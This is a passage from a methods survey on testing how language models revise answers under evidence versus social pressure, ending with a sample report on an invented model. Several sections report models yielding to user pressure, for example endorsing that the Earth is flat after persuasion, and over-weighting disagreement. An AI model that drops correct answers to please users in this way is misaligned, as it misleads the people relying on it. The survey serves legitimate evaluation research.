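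Llama 3.2 1B was trained in two ways to reduce its Bayesian error. Fine-tuning on its own most consistent answers cut the extra effect of the user's opinion, compared with a stranger's, from 1.16 to 0.12. But this was mainly because the stranger's opinion began to influence the model's answers too, with its effect rising from −0.04 to 0.66. The second method, which trained the model to prefer the more consistent of two answers, left an effect of 0.29 for the stranger's opinion and a further 0.41 for the user's.

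### Sticking to an answer and overreacting to criticism

*BASIL* measures the effect of an opinion given with the question. In most conversations, the model has already answered when the user objects, and its answer is in the text. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues varied whether the model could see that answer.

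In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then described advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no advice. They either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They tested each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions. They calculated Gemma's confidence from token probabilities, adjusted to match its actual accuracy, and compared it with that of an ideal observer that started from the same confidence.

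| Advice | Answer changed, first answer hidden | Answer changed, first answer shown | Confidence minus ideal, hidden | Confidence minus ideal, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Seeing its own answer, without any advice, made the model overconfident by 0.21. When its answer was hidden and an adviser disagreed, the model was underconfident by 0.30. When the answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, the two errors largely offset each other, leaving the model's confidence within 0.09 of the ideal. This is the usual situation in a chat, and a tester who measured only this condition would have concluded that the model was fairly well calibrated.

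The 85% alone doesn't prove overreaction, because many of the advisers were more accurate than the model was confident. The confidence levels at which the model switched are stronger evidence. An ideal observer with an adviser that is right 60% of the time switches only if its own confidence is below 0.60. With the same adviser and its first answer hidden, Gemma switched half of the time at a confidence of 0.92. With an adviser that was right 70% of the time, the figure was 0.96. With one that was right 50% of the time, this experiment's version of the broken scanner, it was 0.77, even though that adviser's disagreement contained no evidence.

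Kumaran and colleagues also report that opposing advice changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it only 1.10 times as much. They take this as evidence against plain sycophancy as the explanation, since a sycophantic model would overweight agreement as well. Part of the asymmetry may arise because the ratios compare changes in probability instead of log-odds. If a model starts at 0.90 confidence, advice that is 80% accurate should raise its confidence to 0.97 when supporting and lower it to 0.69 when opposing. A model that tripled the weight of both in log-odds would get ratios of about 1.3 for supporting advice and 3.7 for opposing advice. The model's overreaction to advisers at chance level doesn't depend on which scale is used.

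Further experiments narrowed down why the model tends to keep an answer it can see. The effect remained when the cities were fictitious and all the latitudes were in the prompt, so the cause wasn't text in the context outweighing knowledge from training. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, with the answer changing in 33.2% of cases when shown and 31.3% when hidden. This difference is hard to justify as a response to evidence, because another model's answer offers a second opinion, while the model's own answer mostly repeats what it could work out again.

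A third variant added the missing cases, where the first answer is wrong. The model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. So it wasn't simply copying the first answer, but it still kept an obviously wrong one in about a quarter of cases, averaged over all kinds of advice.

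GPT-4o showed both tendencies. The reasoning model o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but its token probabilities weren't available. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model couldn't use the advice at all. These models are now old, and the experiment is worth repeating on current ones.

The results also can't be compared directly with *BASIL*'s, which come from probabilities that the models stated. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than its chance of being right. If so, a stated probability that barely moves after criticism could reflect commitment, and a tester should also collect token probabilities where the interface provides them.

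### How the user puts it

Users rarely state how accurate an adviser is. They use phrases such as "I think", "everyone knows" or "I read in the manual", which mix information with pressure. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) sorted such phrases along four dimensions and into 17 finer types, then paired them with facts about the world to test whether models followed the user or their own prior knowledge. The examples below illustrate the four dimensions.

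| Dimension | One way to put it | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Form | "The museum closed in 2019." | "Since the museum closed in 2019, where can I see the collection?" |
| Evidence cited | "I heard that it closed." | "I saw the notice on the door." |
| Certainty | "It may have closed." | "It has definitely closed." |
| Tone | "Could you check whether it closed?" | "It closed. Stop arguing." |

A model should respond to some of these differences. Someone who saw the notice has better evidence than someone who heard a rumour, and a speaker's certainty can be evidence if she is usually right when certain. There is much less reason for tone to affect the answer when everything else is equal. Presupposing a claim, as the question about the collection does, gives no more evidence for it than stating it plainly, but makes it easier to accept without checking.

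Across 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, Du and colleagues found that some expressions persuaded models more consistently than others. Larger models tended to follow the user less than smaller ones, and instruction-trained models less than models without that training. A model without instruction training mainly continues text, and a text that asserts something usually goes on as if it were true, so the model's agreement with the user may be good prediction rather than deference. The second result therefore may not conflict with the idea that training on human ratings causes deference.

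A small change of wording can also have a large effect within one experiment. When Atwell and colleagues replaced "believes" with "is pretty sure" for Llama 3.2 3B, the total shift towards the user's opinion doubled from 0.55 to 1.11. The effect of a stranger's opinion also rose, from −0.08 to 0.25, so some of the increase may be a sensible response to greater certainty. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* reports a test of nine models with 18 expressions, in which models' known weakness at acknowledging that a user holds a false belief shrank or even disappeared with some phrasings. A result based on one way of saying "I believe" may therefore apply only to that phrase, so each cell of a crossed design needs several wordings.

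### Pressure over many turns and many sessions

A determined user can apply much more pressure than a single objection. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five propositions, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, without offering evidence against the propositions themselves. Their tactics included appealing to friendship and trust, arguing that the model couldn't verify what it had learned, exploiting its earlier concessions, and shifting the discussion to the nature of argument. The next move depended on the model's last reply, and a conversation ended when the model endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

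Sokol and colleagues compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026. They found ways to get models in both groups to give in to pressure, although some newer models held out longer and rejected pressure that had worked before. In one conversation, a model accepted that friends should trust each other and then agreed that Barcelona was the capital of Spain. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 eventually said that the Earth is flat after the researchers questioned their reliance on scientific authorities.

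Such a search shows that a model can give way, but not how often it does. If each route had only a 5% chance of success, a tester who tried forty independent routes would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that worked. The study also consists entirely of hold items, so a model that could never revise its answers would get a perfect result. Running the same conversations on minor facts would show whether models protect central beliefs any better, which is the question in the title. Dies and colleagues used a gentler version of the same pressure when they tested their stability scores with repeated doubts. Another version of the study could add one piece of real evidence late in the conversation, to test whether the models that resist pressure still revise their answers in response to evidence.

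Pressure can also build up over weeks. *BeliefShift*, a benchmark by Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), contains 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions between a user and an assistant, on health, politics, personal values and products. Between sessions, the user's opinion stays the same, changes because of new evidence, or contradicts what the user said earlier. In a fourth kind of transition, there is no new evidence, but the model has an opportunity to nudge the user. Myakala and colleagues call a change without evidence *drift*. After every session, annotators recorded the user's position on scales from −1 to 1 and logged any new facts.

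The benchmark scores how well a model tracks the user's beliefs, and the model's own beliefs don't enter the score. After a session with new evidence, the score is

1 − (distance between the model's estimate and the user's new position) / (distance between the user's old and new positions),

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a user's view of a treatment moves from −0.5 to 0.3 and the model puts it at 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. A model that keeps the old estimate scores 0. The measure becomes harsh when the user moves only slightly, because the same error of 0.2 after a move of 0.1 scores −1.

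Seven models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a trade-off: those that adapted strongly to the user resisted drift poorly, and those that stayed close to the facts missed legitimate changes in the user's opinion. This trade-off concerns memory and influence more than sycophancy, because a model can correctly record a user's new view of vaccines without adopting it. But the same schedule of sessions could be used to test the model's own beliefs. A tester could ask the model for its own estimate after every session and use the log to check whether each change followed new facts or only the user's repeated opinion.

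### What developers ask of their models

The developers' guidelines tell models not to yield to social pressure but still allow them to change their answers for other reasons. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, warned against sycophancy. It said that the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the assistant should not change its position solely to agree with the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be calibrated about its confidence and to give honest opinions even when people would rather hear something else.

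Parts of these norms are directly testable. Phrases like those Du and colleagues used can test whether wording changes a factual answer, provided the phrases contain the same evidence. *BASIL*'s comparison between the user and a stranger comes close to testing whether a model changes its answer "solely to agree with the user". Testing calibration requires an exact standard, as in the experiment with the fictitious adviser, and a model can fail by revising too little as well as too much. If a model is 70% confident in one of two answers and an 80% reliable source says that answer is wrong, the model should say it now thinks the other answer is more likely. If it kept its original answer, it would pass a test for sycophancy but still fall short of what Anthropic asks.

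## Ruling out other explanations and reporting the result

A model may change its answer without new evidence because the user pressured it, because the order of the options affected it, or because it answered a slightly different question from the one the tester intended. When a model keeps its answer after a correction, it may have considered the correction and rejected it, or it may have used the wrong line from the conversation. Controls can separate these explanations because each one predicts a different pattern of errors.

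### Copying an old value from the context

Suppose a user asks for gluten-free meals and later switches to Mediterranean ones, but the model still plans gluten-free meals. This looks like inertia, but it could also be what *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls *stale binding*, where the model answers with an earlier value of the right variable although the context also contains the current one. The menu is the same in both cases, but the remedy is better evidence if the model gives the correction too little weight, and help finding the current value if it uses the old one.

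Stale binding shows up as wrong answers that are old values of the same variable. Guo and colleagues reassigned one variable repeatedly in a text padded with unrelated lines. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of that variable. In control texts of the same length, where the variable never changed, the model was almost always right. GPT-4o and models with around 70 billion parameters handled more changes but still made mistakes when the text contained 64 old values. These models made no mistakes on texts of the same length without changes, so length wasn't the cause.

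Multiple-choice questions can hide a model's tendency to repeat outdated answers. When tested on preferences that change, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with and without answer options, but 82.1% of its free-form errors repeated an old preference, compared with 29.4% of its multiple-choice errors. Testers should collect free-form answers and record which old value, if any, each wrong answer repeats.

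They should also be careful about mentioning the old value in a correction. Guo and colleagues took a remark that explicitly described the old value as out of date and moved it closer to the question without changing its wording. Qwen then gave the old answer 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, while GPT-4o never gave it in either position. So a correction like "forget what I said about gluten-free" may work worse than "Mediterranean, please", at least in small models.

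Another control is a snapshot, which gives a fresh copy of the model only the current state. In warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's replies ran out of space. Both answered all 40 correctly from snapshots, so they could read the current state but often failed to reconstruct it from the log. Some of these errors may not be stale binding, because a mistake at any of the dependent steps would also produce a wrong answer.

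When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave old answers in dialogues, a probe of their activations still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% and 82.2%, respectively. With shuffled labels, the probability was 3.2% to 6.4%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models keep the new value but fail to select it. They attribute this failure to attention, which determines how much each earlier position contributes to the next token. If the current value gets three times as much attention as each old value, its share is 3/4 when there is one old value but only 3/12 when there are nine. The nine old values together then get more attention than the current one, even though each gets less.

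Shifting attention towards the current value raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 89%, while a written reminder of that value raised it only to 65%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reminder worked better than the shift. A reminder is therefore an easy way to check whether the model could use the new value, but if it doesn't correct the answer, stale binding is still possible.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) suggests that the new value may not always be ready for use. In 304 updates from 258 dialogues, probes could read both the old and the new value at the places where the speakers had mentioned them. But at the point where the model makes its decision, a readout picked the current value over the old one only 48 to 58% of the time, close to chance. The model may store both values without any easily readable mark of which one is current.

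Sometimes a model doesn't revise its answer because the new information never reached it. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), a coding agent reads in a file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold in the file to 50, outside the agent's view, and the agent says that an order of 60 doesn't qualify. Checking that the logged input contains the new information rules out this explanation before any other analysis.

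### When the questions come, and in what order

People weigh early and late evidence differently depending on whether they update as they go or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested language models for the same effect in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* and found that many diverge from human behaviour. The biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors, so testers can't expect the problem to disappear with the next release.

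A pair of reports can reveal such a bias. If one report supports a claim and another, equally strong and independent, opposes it, the model's final answer should match its prior, whichever report comes first. A tester can run both orders, asking some copies of the model for an answer after each report and others only at the end. If the final answer depends on the order of the reports or on when the model was asked, something other than the evidence is also affecting it.

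Position matters even for a single piece of evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same finding first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten short texts, with identical neutral texts in the other places. In four of the model settings tested, including Qwen3 with and without reasoning, the finding changed the model's stated belief more when it came first. A revision test that always puts the correction last would probably underestimate how much these models revise their answers.

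The order of the tester's questions can also affect the answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether the likelihood questions came before or after the questions about the prior and posterior. Rewording one of the scenarios did not detectably change the posteriors. Asking each question in its own copy of the conversation avoids the effect of question order.

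Researchers usually correct for bias from the order of answer options by counterbalancing, listing the options in one order for half of the items and in the other order for the rest. The direction of the bias can change with the question format. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer openly, but the last-listed option by 23.3 points on yes-or-no questions. A correction measured in one format would have worsened the bias in the other.

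### The protocol for asking

Testers already have to keep the readout fixed, but protocols can differ even within one readout. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed models a few points on a curve and asked for its height elsewhere, either in a separate prompt for each height or in one reply for all of them. The joint replies gave more coherent curves because each number depends on the numbers before it, but these curves fitted the given points less well.

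The protocol also affected how much new text changed the models' predictions. Lei and Cooper added a warning that the points didn't determine a unique curve. With separate prompts, this warning made the predictions spread out, as it should, while an unrelated warning had little effect. With joint replies, the relevant warning had a smaller effect, so a tester who used only joint replies might conclude that it had none.

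When Lei and Cooper revealed the points one at a time, the models' confidence fell and then recovered, and the order of the points determined when it was lowest. The models could also make different final predictions after seeing the same complete set of points. A standard statistical method given the same sequences reached the same final prediction every time.

Models often state probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, which leaves no room to measure a further move in that direction. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking for one probability with asking for five candidate estimates and their weights. Across 15 model configurations, asking for five estimates reduced the share of these extreme answers by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In many configurations, it also reduced how far the answers moved with new information, so neither format is better in every respect.

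The number of answers a tester averages also affects the result. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5 in half of its replies, and 0.3 and 0.5 in the other half. Each reply is incoherent because its probabilities don't sum to 1, but the averages are 0.5 and 0.5, which do. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging never raises the guaranteed profit from betting against a model.

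Testers can choose between formats by sending both to copies of the same state. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) did this at identical positions in a game and set the rule for choosing a format in advance. Without such a rule, testers may be tempted to pick whichever format gives the more interesting result.

### Wording that changes the question

A rewording can lead the model to answer a different question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open models statements such as "I believe that X", followed by "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones, while with "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points lower for true claims.

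These two gaps differ by 64 points, but that difference doesn't measure how wording affects revision. No model's accuracy necessarily changed by 64 points, and the models only had to confirm what the user had said, without revising an answer. Many of them checked whether the claim was true instead. When the prompt forbade fact-checking, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for phrases such as "I think", so the models could do the task once they understood it. Changing the order of the options didn't explain the result.

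In a revision test, a reply that answers a related but different question is a sign that the model misunderstood the task. For example, when asked what follows from a reported fact, the model might discuss whether the report is true. To check for this, testers can use a control version that states the task explicitly, such as "assume the report is correct". If the answer then changes as it should, the original wording had made the task unclear.

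Wording can also carry information. Jhang introduced the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 configurations, the hearsay version moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 points less in the expected direction. Some discount for hearsay is reasonable, but a simple discount can't explain why hearsay also made answers move in the wrong direction more often in several configurations. Jhang had decided beforehand that differences under 5 points were too small to matter, so some of these effects are reliable but unimportant. The data record only the expected direction of each change, so they can't show whether any model moved too far or not far enough.

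### Consistent text without a consistent belief

A model can avoid contradicting itself without still holding the belief it first expressed. Suppose it writes that a crate is in the North warehouse, reads a long irrelevant report, and writes "North" again. It may still believe the crate is there, or it may only be repeating its earlier words. Models also sometimes keep a belief but make a logical error when explaining it.

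*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* uses questions on which every option is correct to separate the two. Size alone did not make models' beliefs more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the models with this training also made more logical errors, so consistent wording is a poor substitute for measuring belief.

A model shows surface consistency when its answer stays the same but the decisions based on that answer change. To check for this, a tester can remove the model's earlier answer from one copy of the conversation and ask the model there which warehouse a driver should go to. If it chooses South, the repeated "North" came from the earlier text. Testing several such decisions is better than testing one, since a single odd choice may be noise.

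### Neutral passages, duplicates and tolerances

Testers can measure how much an answer changes after a neutral passage of equal length, such as the library description in the coin tests, and subtract that from the change after the evidence. If an answer falls from 0.60 to 0.48 after the evidence and to 0.55 after the neutral passage, only 0.07 of the 0.12 fall is due to the content of the evidence.

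A filler passage has to be neutral in its effect as well as its topic. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) tested how models respond to another assistant's disagreement. It includes a condition in which nobody disagrees and the model is only asked to reflect, which measures how often the model changes its answer without any disagreement. The paper keeps its prompts similar in length by adding sentences such as "Take a moment to consider the excerpt before responding." These are instructions, and some conditions contain more of them than others, so the paper relies more on a comparison without any filler. A paragraph about beekeeping would be safer because it doesn't prompt the model to think again.

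*BeliefScope* (2026) uses one control for evidence and another for pressure. It compares a prompt that contains the evidence with one that lacks it, and a prompt that contains pressure with one that contains an inert message. It also records probabilities, choices and actions separately, so a change in one can't hide a lack of change in another.

To measure the noise level, the tester asks the same question in two equivalent wordings, with no new information, and records how much the answers differ. Repeating one wording isn't enough, because the answers often don't vary at all. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, 82.7% of the combinations of item and model gave the same answer in all 33 draws. Rewording can still change the answers a great deal. When Dies and colleagues swapped the order of the two statements in "x and P", which doesn't change its logical meaning, the estimated conditional probabilities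 changed, much more in some models and topics than in others.

Noise also limits how closely two states can match. If each reading has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the tolerance is 0.02, two states with the same underlying belief will pass as matched only 36% of the time. Averaging 25 independent readings per state raises this to 98%. The tester should set the tolerance before looking at the responses to new evidence, then take fresh readings of the selected pairs. Otherwise some pairs will match only because their errors cancelled out.

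### With and without visible reasoning

Written reasoning can change the result so much that a report should treat tests with and without it as separate. Li and colleagues found such a change when models wrote down their counts of coin tosses. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) also found it in ordinary language, when a speaker cancels an implied meaning. For example, "Some guests left" suggests that others stayed, until the speaker adds that everyone left. On such items, Qwen3-4B updated correctly in 30.4% of cases without reasoning and 82.6% with it.

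Reasoning doesn't always help. On constructed conversations, the same model scored 87.5% without reasoning and 86.8% with it, and Qwen3-1.7B got worse with reasoning on naturally occurring ones. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* that extra reasoning didn't always improve estimates of unknown quantities. Guo and colleagues report that with 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o still returned old values on 32 of 36 prompts after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 answered all 36 correctly.

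A tester should therefore run the same items with and without reasoning. If the model fails only without reasoning, it can revise its answers but doesn't do so when answering quickly. A score pooled across the two settings would not describe the model's behavior in either one.

### A sample report

The following report is about an invented model called Larch. In each item, a shipment has a 60% chance of arriving on time. The depot sends a warning before 80% of late shipments and 20% of on-time ones. By Bayes' rule, a warning lowers the chance of on-time arrival to 0.12/0.44, or about 27%.

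| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Readout | Stated probability of arriving on time, as a whole percentage; one answer per copy, always the likeliest token; earlier and later answers from separate copies |
| Prior | 0.60 on average |
| Revise items | 80, with a warning about the shipment |
| Hold items | 80, with a warning about an unrelated shipment |
| Restore items | 80, with a warning, then news that a fault had triggered warnings for every shipment |
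| Order | Half of the prompts give the on-time rate first, half the depot's error rates |
| Noise level | 95% of reworded duplicates differ by no more than 0.05 |

The next table gives the average change from the prior, with 95% intervals in brackets. The restore row covers only items on which Larch had first responded to the warning. There were 45 such items out of 80 without reasoning, and all 80 with reasoning.

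| Condition | Required | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise | −0.33 | −0.18 (−0.22 to −0.14) | −0.32 (−0.33 to −0.31) |
| Neutral passage instead of the warning | 0 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| Hold | 0 | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| Restore, after the withdrawal | 0 | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.06) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Revise, with all facts in one message | −0.33 | −0.32 (−0.33 to −0.31) | −0.32 (−0.33 to −0.31) |

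The data on revise items support this sentence:

When Larch answered without writing out its reasoning, it lowered its stated probability of on-time arrival by an average of 0.18 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.22) after a separate depot warning. It should have lowered it by 0.33.

On 44 of the 80 revise items, Larch made roughly the full change, and on the other 36 it repeated the 60% from the prompt. It would therefore be wrong to report that Larch gives new evidence about half the weight it deserves, because no answer gave the warning half its proper weight. Larch can weigh a warning properly, since it came close to the correct probability when it reasoned first or when a single message contained all the facts.

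The interval doesn't support the stronger sentence either, because it describes only the variation among shipments written from the same template. Another kind of evidence, or a prior of 0.90, could give a different result. The 36 unchanged answers look more like copying from the context than a judgement that the warning was weak. To test this, the tester could write the on-time rate as "12 of the last 20 shipments", so that the prompt contains no percentage to copy.
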